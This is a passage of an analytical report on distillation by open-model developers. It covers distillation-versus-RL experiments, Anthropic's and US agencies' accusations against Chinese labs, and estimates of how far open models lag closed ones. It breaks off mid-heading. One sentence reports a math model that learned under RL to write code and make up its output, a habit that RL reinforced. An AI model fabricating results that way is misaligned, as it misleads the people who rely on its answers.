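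Javaheri and colleagues trained several small models on the same mathematics questions in three ways: by distillation, by RL, and by distillation followed by RL. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained by RL. These are average scores on three mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
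| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

RL alone beat distillation alone for every model in the table, and combining them beat either one. For the Qwen models, RL alone produced more than 90% of the combined gain, so distillation added little. RL alone produced 78% of the combined gain for Llama and only 38% for Gemma.

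The cold-start account also predicts that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve at all. To check this, Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and estimated how often a model would succeed at least once in many tries. Distillation raised that figure more than RL did, although RL raised accuracy on a single try more. They attribute this to distillation heavily penalising a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher would write. The student therefore spreads probability over more kinds of answer, some of them wrong, while RL concentrates it on answers that already work.

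Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.7% after distillation and 79.3% after RL, the only case in which distillation scored higher. The model tended to write Python code and then make up the output. This often led to the right answer, so RL strengthened the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's examples contained no code.

The models that learned by RL alone may still have been influenced by other models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on RL start from models whose developers haven't disclosed their pretraining data. Some of the Qwen models' pretraining text could therefore have come from a stronger model. Qwen2.5 models also tend to improve under RL even when the rewards are meaningless, which makes their gains hard to interpret. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore better evidence, and the teacher mattered more in those experiments.

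*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tests a method in which a teacher guides the student's reinforcement learning (RL). In one comparison, the student's score rose from 44.5 to 56.0 with the teacher and to 52.8 with RL alone. RL alone therefore achieved 72% of the gain made with the teacher, close to the figure for Llama.

#### How much the start matters

Beren Millidge doubts that distillation matters much. He argues that the big gains come from RL, which can build on a weak first signal in surprisingly few steps, and that getting this signal is rarely what holds a developer back. In his account, the harder problems, which followers have to solve themselves, are building varied environments that a model can't cheat, coping with unreliable checkers, and running training fast enough that the attempts don't come from an outdated version of the model.

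Lambert also thinks that RL limits what distillation can do, but he puts more emphasis on its uneven benefits. A developer without a full training pipeline for a skill can quickly improve a lot by distilling from the best model at it. This is hard to do well, because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason. Javaheri and colleagues found an example when they replaced their usual teacher with the newer Qwen3-14B. The distilled Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.4%, down from 70.0% before they trained it. One possible cause is that the newer teacher writes longer responses than the test allowed, but developers have to discover such problems by experiment.

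The experiments support Millidge's view for mathematics, where answers are easy to check and base models are already fairly good. They provide less evidence about skills at which a follower's model almost never succeeds at first.

### Agents and longer tasks

Commercial demand has moved towards agents, which use tools and take many steps to finish a task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned to operate websites from a frontier model's successful runs. Models of that size had trailed the frontier by more than 22 points on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The trained model scored 41.5%, ahead of the older closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but behind single frontier models, which scored over 50%. It also gained 18.2 points on workplace tasks from platforms it had never seen,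 so its skills carried over beyond the training sites.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the teacher's contribution more cleanly. Its student can consult a stronger closed model while practising long tasks, but takes the tests alone. The full method reached an average success rate of 59.8% across five kinds of task. A variant in which the student learned from its own verified successes, without the stronger model, reached 52.1%, so the stronger model added 7.7 points. Training the student to imitate the advised responses gave 55.4%, which suggests that it learns more when training builds on its own attempts.

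A developer can also transfer a teacher's knowledge without changing the student's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) covers methods that store this knowledge in other parts of the agent. These methods may cost followers less than training, and counts of training tokens don't capture them.

The largest student in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's. The benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs could rise or fall with the student's size. Larger students can absorb more, as the R1 results show, but they also start with stronger abilities and so have less need of a cold start.

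### Other teachers

If the leaders' models disappeared, followers could turn to three other kinds of teacher.

A developer's own models are the most obvious teachers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek trained R1's Qwen students in the same way. The teacher doesn't have to be much larger than the student. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.4% when taught by an RL-trained version of itself, compared with 80.1% when taught by the 14B teacher. A follower can therefore run RL on a model, have it write examples, and start training the next model on them, as DeepSeek did in several rounds with R1.

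A model's earlier checkpoints can also be useful teachers. Agents lose some skills as RL teaches them others. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) uses these checkpoints to teach a model the skills it has lost, and improves on plain GRPO in all five areas tested. Another approach gave the current model extra information and used it as its own teacher. In the question-answering tests, this left scores within a point of the starting model's. A teacher has to be able to do something the student can't, and an old checkpoint only recovers abilities the developer has already produced.

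**Other developers' open models** are the second kind of teacher, and the Olmo 3 team relied on them. *ActionOPD* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash to teach agent skills to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points, and the students taught by DeepSeek's model, the stronger teacher, finished with higher scores. Followers can see an open model's full probabilities, so they can use the 2015 method and its descendants, which they can't do through a closed interface. But they have to run the teacher on their own chips. Lambert describes buying outputs through an interface as a shortcut to more compute, and losing it would hurt a company that is short of chips more than others.

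**Human experts** are the third source of training data. Millidge regards the expert-written data that American companies buy as distillation from people. Experts can teach skills that no model has yet, but the smaller Chinese companies would struggle to pay them.

A student can also surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, about level with the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for R1, one of its much larger teachers. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses as its teacher a system that makes many model calls on each problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter student never caught up with this system, whatever the data or length of training, but a 4-billion-parameter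 student surpassed it. These cases depend on the student having enough capacity, or on further training of its own.

An open teacher can be no better than the best open model available, and that model may have learned from closed ones. When Lambert wrote in February 2026, no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, but he expected that advantage to shrink within months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led October's test of coding agents, is a strong open teacher for that skill. It was far behind in scientific research, so a follower without access to closed models would have to make up the difference there with its own reinforcement learning or with examples from working scientists.

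## How much open-model developers have used closed models

The makers of the best open models rarely disclose how many outputs they have collected from closed models, and experiments on what a small model gains from a stronger model's outputs don't show this. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the closed models, above all Anthropic, which has published the number of exchanges (a request and the model's response) for each developer.

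### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on it without permission. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven developers and gave much higher counts.

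| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | Coding agents, tool use |
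| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, data for fine-tuning and RL |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so a count of its own requests would miss them.

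The columns cover different periods, so they can't be added up or compared directly. But DeepSeek's rate in July was about 860,000 exchanges a day, several times its whole February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

Followers used Claude for more than copying its answers. DeepSeek had it grade answers against written criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward in RL. Z.ai had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba used it to help build RL environments and to research model architectures. This kind of help can also speed up a follower's own engineers, so some progress that looks independent may depend on leaders too. Other models, including the best open ones, can do the same work, though perhaps not as well.

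The counts also include exchanges that never became training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the counts or determine which exchanges mattered.

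### Replies from China and other records

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to Anthropic or to journalists when TechInformed covered the February accusation. Alibaba hadn't answered the state-owned *Global Times* when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba.

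In July, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American claims as lacking any evidence and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry again called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. That description is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it happened, and neither statement disputes a particular count.

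Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries several examples:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.
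- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents to train a smaller model to do the same.

These documents show that distilling American models is ordinary practice in China and that researchers describe it openly. They contain much less evidence about the best open models. The projects improved smaller or existing models, often using teacher models well behind the frontier, and the government documents encourage distillation mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

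The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, collected the accusations in an October report. The report's interactive companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, counts at least 44.8 million Claude exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. This total adds Anthropic's February figures to 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, so it doesn't corroborate Anthropic's figures. SCSP labels them allegations that nobody has independently verified, and cautions that "Convergence does not establish causation".

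American security agencies have made the strongest claim. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation that had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither this advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

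Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said that public information doesn't show how much this helps them, and that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. In her view, several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much. She cited a recent breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data, much of which could probably train advanced models, and a count of exchanges wouldn't include that kind of loss.

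Toner testified before Anthropic published its larger counts. Those counts strengthen the evidence of use, but they don't remove her doubt about its effect.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reuters (2026) reported that on 22 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most capable public model. Kratsios gave no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable, and researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed for distillation, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

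Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval between the two releases.

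Moonshot couldn't have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks, so Fable can't be the source of most of K3's knowledge. But developers use another model's outputs mainly after pretraining, when a small set of examples can matter, as it did for R1. Developers can also switch quickly to a new model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot could therefore have done a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, though this would have left little time for RL afterwards.

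Anthropic's own September account doesn't support the government's claim about Fable. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the campaign it describes as aimed at Fable was run by Z.ai, which abandoned it. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. K3 may well have learned something from Opus, since some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges came early enough. The public record supports that possibility better than it supports the government's claim.

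The same question applies to K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot trained it with more RL and released it in the autumn, when Fable had been public for months. Nobody has published comparable evidence about K3.1 Pro.

### From exchanges to training data

Nathan Lambert used the February counts to estimate the likely effect of the exchanges. In Interconnects, he assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. The data used to fine-tune Ai2's Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. He judged that the two companies had collected enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and he expected their effect to be negligible.

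The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens an exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected only about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set. But the roughly 2.3 million examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set averaged almost 9,000 tokens, close to the bottom of Lambert's range, and reasoning and long coding tasks produce examples of that length. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the American agencies refer only to "billions of tokens" since 2024, which is consistent with almost any estimate.

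Counting examples instead of tokens avoids the problem. In February, Moonshot had about 1.5 times as many exchanges as Olmo 3 had fine-tuning examples, and MiniMax had almost six times as many. Alibaba's September figure is about 65 times Olmo 3's. By this measure, each company had enough to build a large fine-tuning set even after discarding most of what it collected.

Lambert wrote before the September figures came out, and they change at least one of his conclusions. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July were 80 times its earlier total, too many to dismiss as a small team's experiment. They came after DeepSeek released V4, so they could help only later models.

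Even the new totals are small compared with the rest of a model's training data. Under Lambert's assumption, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contain 230 to 575 billion tokens. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 20 to 50 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, the exchanges contain between 0.5% and 3% as much text as the pretraining data. This comparison understates the importance of distillation, because a model learns more from a strong model's answer to a well-chosen question than from an average web page. Comparing the exchanges with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data alone overstates it, because that leaves out pretraining and RL.

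The price suggests the outputs were a bargain. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million and 150 billion $7.5 million. Even $20 million is about a seventh of what MiniMax alone spent on research compute in a year.

The number of outputs a developer collects is a poor guide to how well its model performs. Alibaba's count was more than six times Moonshot's over the same three months, but Moonshot made the highest-scoring open-weight model of the autumn. The comparison is weak because the two companies also differ in chips, staff and aims, but it gives no sign that the developer with the most outputs gained the most.

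### Why the same figures support both readings

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the developers it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In July, it credited distillation with bringing them within months of the frontier. Lambert concluded from the February figures that distillation was not a crucial factor in these companies' post-training. He also thought its effect would be hard to measure in months of lag.

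The disagreement is partly about whether to compare distillation's effect with a follower's lag or with its total progress. Suppose a follower is four months behind the frontier with Claude's outputs and would be seven months behind without them. Distillation has cut the lag by three months, or nearly half, so Anthropic could fairly say that it keeps followers close. But over three years, the follower has advanced as far as the leader did in 32 months, and about 29 months of that progress would have happened without distillation. Lambert could fairly say that other work produced most of it. The count of exchanges is consistent with both readings and doesn't show whether three months is the right number.

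Anthropic and Lambert also make different assumptions about what the developers would have done without Claude. Anthropic emphasises that training on Claude's outputs is much cheaper than training from scratch. Lambert points out that most uses of these models are mundane, such as cleaning up data the developer already has, and that many models can do this work. Losing Claude would set a developer back only a little if its next-best option were another open model, but a lot if it had to solve a hard agent task from scratch.

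Anthropic has evidence that could narrow the disagreement. It watched MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it found in its own research that distillation produces "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than followers had collected. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the gain. Even that figure wouldn't be enough without a measurement of the same model trained with the same money spent on other data.

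Insiders also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and none of the three gave a figure for its contribution.

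### American developers who build on Chinese models

Several prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling. The Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

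These examples show that training on another developer's outputs is normal in both countries, and that developers with legal access to every American model sometimes choose a Chinese one. That choice doesn't prove that the Chinese model's outputs are as good for training. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors, so an American company may pick Kimi because it has permission to train on Kimi's outputs. Price may also be a reason, since K3 cost $15 per million output tokens in July, less than a third of Fable 5's price.

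Most of the borrowers are also not frontier leaders. Cursor and DoorDash sell products that use models, and Thinking Machines is itself a follower. Nobody has shown that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its best models on Chinese outputs, and in most skills a leader would gain little from training on a weaker model's outputs. It matters more for the ratchet objection that an open model trained partly on Claude's outputs can in turn help train another developer's model. If Kimi learned from Claude and Inkling learned from Kimi, cutting off Inkling's maker from Claude wouldn't remove Claude's influence.

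### Use that nobody counted, and use that nobody needed

All the published counts by developer come from Anthropic, which has several reasons to choose alarming figures. It competes with the developers it accuses, and it wants tighter controls on chip exports, which it says distillation makes more necessary. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. These interests call for more caution about Anthropic's interpretation than about its counts, since it would risk a great deal by inventing millions of requests.

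The true total is probably higher than the published one, because Anthropic can't count what it failed to detect or conversations that developers bought from other people. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, but haven't published counts like Anthropic's. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to systematically harvest outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

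Collecting outputs on this scale shows only that followers find them worth the expense, not that they *need* them. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice. This implies that followers need continued access to the outputs, which may soon be tested. Anthropic reported in October that, on early results, new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. It had also seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

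If those safeguards hold, the open models of 2027 will have learned much less from Claude than those of 2026. If open models then lag further behind closed ones, that would be evidence that Claude's outputs had mattered. Open-model developers can weaken this test by switching to other companies' models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google's and Meta's. The US government also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips in November, so if the lag grows, it will be hard to say which restriction was responsible.

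## What the gap between open and closed models shows about its cause

If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, losing access to those outputs should lengthen their lag. Testing this requires a reliable measure of the lag. Estimates for 2026 range from four to ten months, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it measured how many months after the best closed model the best open model reached each score. From January 2023 onwards, open models trailed by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to match GPT-4.

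DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, but Epoch AI counts a difference that small as a tie. It used the same rule to measure how far open models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the closed frontier wasn't significantly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, but it grew to six when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

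Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. The first closed model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag under the strict rule is five months. If a 1.9-point difference counts as noise, the two models are level, and Kimi K2.6's lag starts only with the first closed model that was clearly better.

The four-month figure also seems to understate how far open models lag. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

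Epoch AI gives two more reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Leaders also don't always release their best models, so the index leaves out some of the frontier.

Another analysis from 2026 tests the first of these directly. It covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are mostly kept from developers. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model passes each one. The current lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

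SemiAnalysis came to a more favourable conclusion about open models. It uses different benchmarks for each of its three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), because a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all do well on it. Within an era, the best result on each test counts as 100, and a model's score is its average over the tests. SemiAnalysis then measures how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era.

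Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cybersecurity skills on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed on the short tasks like closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its own cybersecurity index at six to seven months.

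| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | First closed model of the agent era | 4.8 to 6 months |
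| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

### Looking back and looking forward

The lag at a given level of capability is the time from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open model first does. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the lag was 4.3 months wherever R1 was the first open model to match o1-preview. Researchers can date this lag to September 2024, when the closed model came out, or to January 2025, when the open one did.

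The backward-looking gap is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The ratchet objection is about the forward-looking gap, because it concerns what happens after a leader advances. Nobody can measure that gap for a new closed model until an open model matches it.

Averaging only the forward gaps that have already closed makes recent gaps look too short, because the long ones haven't closed yet. Suppose leaders reach two new levels in January, and open models match one after four months and the other after twelve. An analyst who takes the average in June sees only the first gap and reports a lag of four months. By the following January, the average is eight months.

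The 17-benchmark analysis and Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026 avoid this by looking backwards, but a backward-looking figure can include very old gaps. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, Kimi K2.5 passed a mark that a closed model had passed ten months earlier. This was recorded as a ten-month gap, although Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

SemiAnalysis measures something closer to the forward-looking gap, but only for the first closed model of each era. By the time an open model matches that one, the leaders have moved further ahead. For example, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The time to match an era's first model can therefore fall while the gap to the current frontier grows, so SemiAnalysis and the 17-benchmark analysis can both be right.

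The halving is based on three eras and depends on which model opened the last one. Measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, open models took six months to catch up, well over half of 8.5 months. The leaders' head starts have also shrunk, from 35.8 points over Meta's Llama 2 at the start of the first era to 12.1 points over R1 at the start of the second.

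### What each cause predicts

As the simple model showed, a steady lag is consistent with almost any mixture of copying and independent progress. But when the lag changes and where it is widest should depend on the cause.

| If followers mainly… | The lag runs from | When a leader withholds a model | Over time, the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy outputs | the model's public release | followers take longer to match it | narrows after each release, most in the skills they copied |
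| copy methods | the day the method becomes known | little changes, unless the method stays secret too | jumps with each new method, then closes |
| rely on their own compute | nothing the leader does | nothing changes | follows the ratio of the two sides' compute |

#### Private and public tests

Copied methods and extra compute should each help a model about equally on tests it has seen and tests it hasn't. Copied outputs might help more on familiar kinds of question, because the developer chooses what to ask the stronger model. Open models' wider lag on private tests therefore fits copied outputs a little better than the other two causes.

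Tuning for benchmarks would explain the gap just as well, and developers can do that without a leader. SemiAnalysis notes that a developer can build practice environments that closely resemble a public test and train on those. Its composite score for agents puts Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, yet its staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's products around the model are better. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its office work, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, such as coding and data analysis, where the closed models did best.

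Some of the difference could also come from how people run the tests. To keep the questions private, testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

At the leaders' recent rates of progress, their tenfold advantage in compute should put them seven to ten months ahead. If the lag is only four months, followers must be making up much of the difference in some other way, perhaps by distillation. If the private figure of eight to ten months is right, the compute gap alone accounts for the lag, and little of it is left to attribute to distillation.

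That holds only if the followers' software is about as efficient as the leaders', which followers could have achieved by copying methods or finding their own. So private tests weaken the case that outputs matter a lot, but they provide little evidence about methods.

A comparison between countries gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A sevenfold difference in compute corresponds to a lead of roughly six to nine months at the same rates, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. This comparison is rough because the totals include chips used to serve customers, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad.

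#### Cycles

SemiAnalysis describes cycles in which a leader jumps ahead and the others then close the gap. This pattern should appear if followers copy the leader's methods, but it would also appear if they worked independently and eventually caught up. A more informative test is whether open models improve faster after a leader's advance.

The Epoch AI scores suggest that they do. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. Seven months later, after R1 and other models had taken up the reasoning approach that o1 introduced, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 146, a gain of nearly two points a month. Open models then almost stopped improving. More than four months after Qwen3, in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.7 points higher, although the closed frontier had climbed about six points from xAI's Grok 4 to Gemini 3 Pro. By April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had gained another five points, in the months after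 leaders' coding agents became popular.

A follower that relied only on steadily growing compute would have improved more evenly. The uneven progress fits copying better, whether of methods or outputs, since each new closed model supplied both a new idea and better examples. But the uncertainty on a single model's score is several points wide, so part of the pause may be noise. A new training method also often gives quick gains at first to anyone who uses it, including a follower who found it alone, so quick gains aren't proof of copying.

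### When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

Occasionally a leader stops sharing one kind of information while other kinds still get out, which is the closest this subject comes to a natural experiment. The first case is o1, which OpenAI sold from September 2024 while hiding its raw reasoning. Followers knew the general approach but couldn't collect the reasoning traces.

Open models matched o1 in 4.3 months by the 17-benchmark method and 8.5 months by SemiAnalysis's, both faster than the 14 months they took to match GPT-4, whose output text anyone could collect. If o1's hidden reasoning traces had been essential, matching it should have taken unusually long.

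This is decent evidence that followers didn't need the traces. Hiding them may still make a difference, though, because GPT-4 and o1 were very different targets. Matching GPT-4 meant building a large pretrained model when few companies had the chips, while DeepSeek could match o1 by adding a comparatively cheap stage of training to a large model it was about to finish anyway. The test was also short, because OpenAI's secrecy no longer held followers back once they could get traces from R1, DeepSeek's open model with visible reasoning.

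The episode can't separate copied methods from independent ones either, since DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1 but scaled it up afterwards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in 2026 and withheld a whole model. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the model.

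Followers therefore got almost none of Mythos Preview's outputs. They did learn that such a model was possible, and they got a hint about how to build one, because Anthropic said the model's hacking skill came from its general ability with code. If followers mainly copy outputs, open models should have taken longer than usual to reach Mythos Preview's level. If proof and general methods are enough, they should have taken about as long as usual.

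#### When similar models became public

The answer depends partly on how long followers had no access to a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, and that wasn't long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and Mythos Preview scores 165. AISI cited both models when it described some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. By the end of April, a follower could pay to use GPT-5.5 as a teacher for its own model.

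Anthropic released its own public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable had Mythos-level ability, but its safeguards passed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Followers therefore still couldn't openly collect the outputs that had made Mythos Preview famous. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also restricted at first. DW reported on 1 July that OpenAI had been asked to limit it to vetted partners.

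#### When an open model caught up

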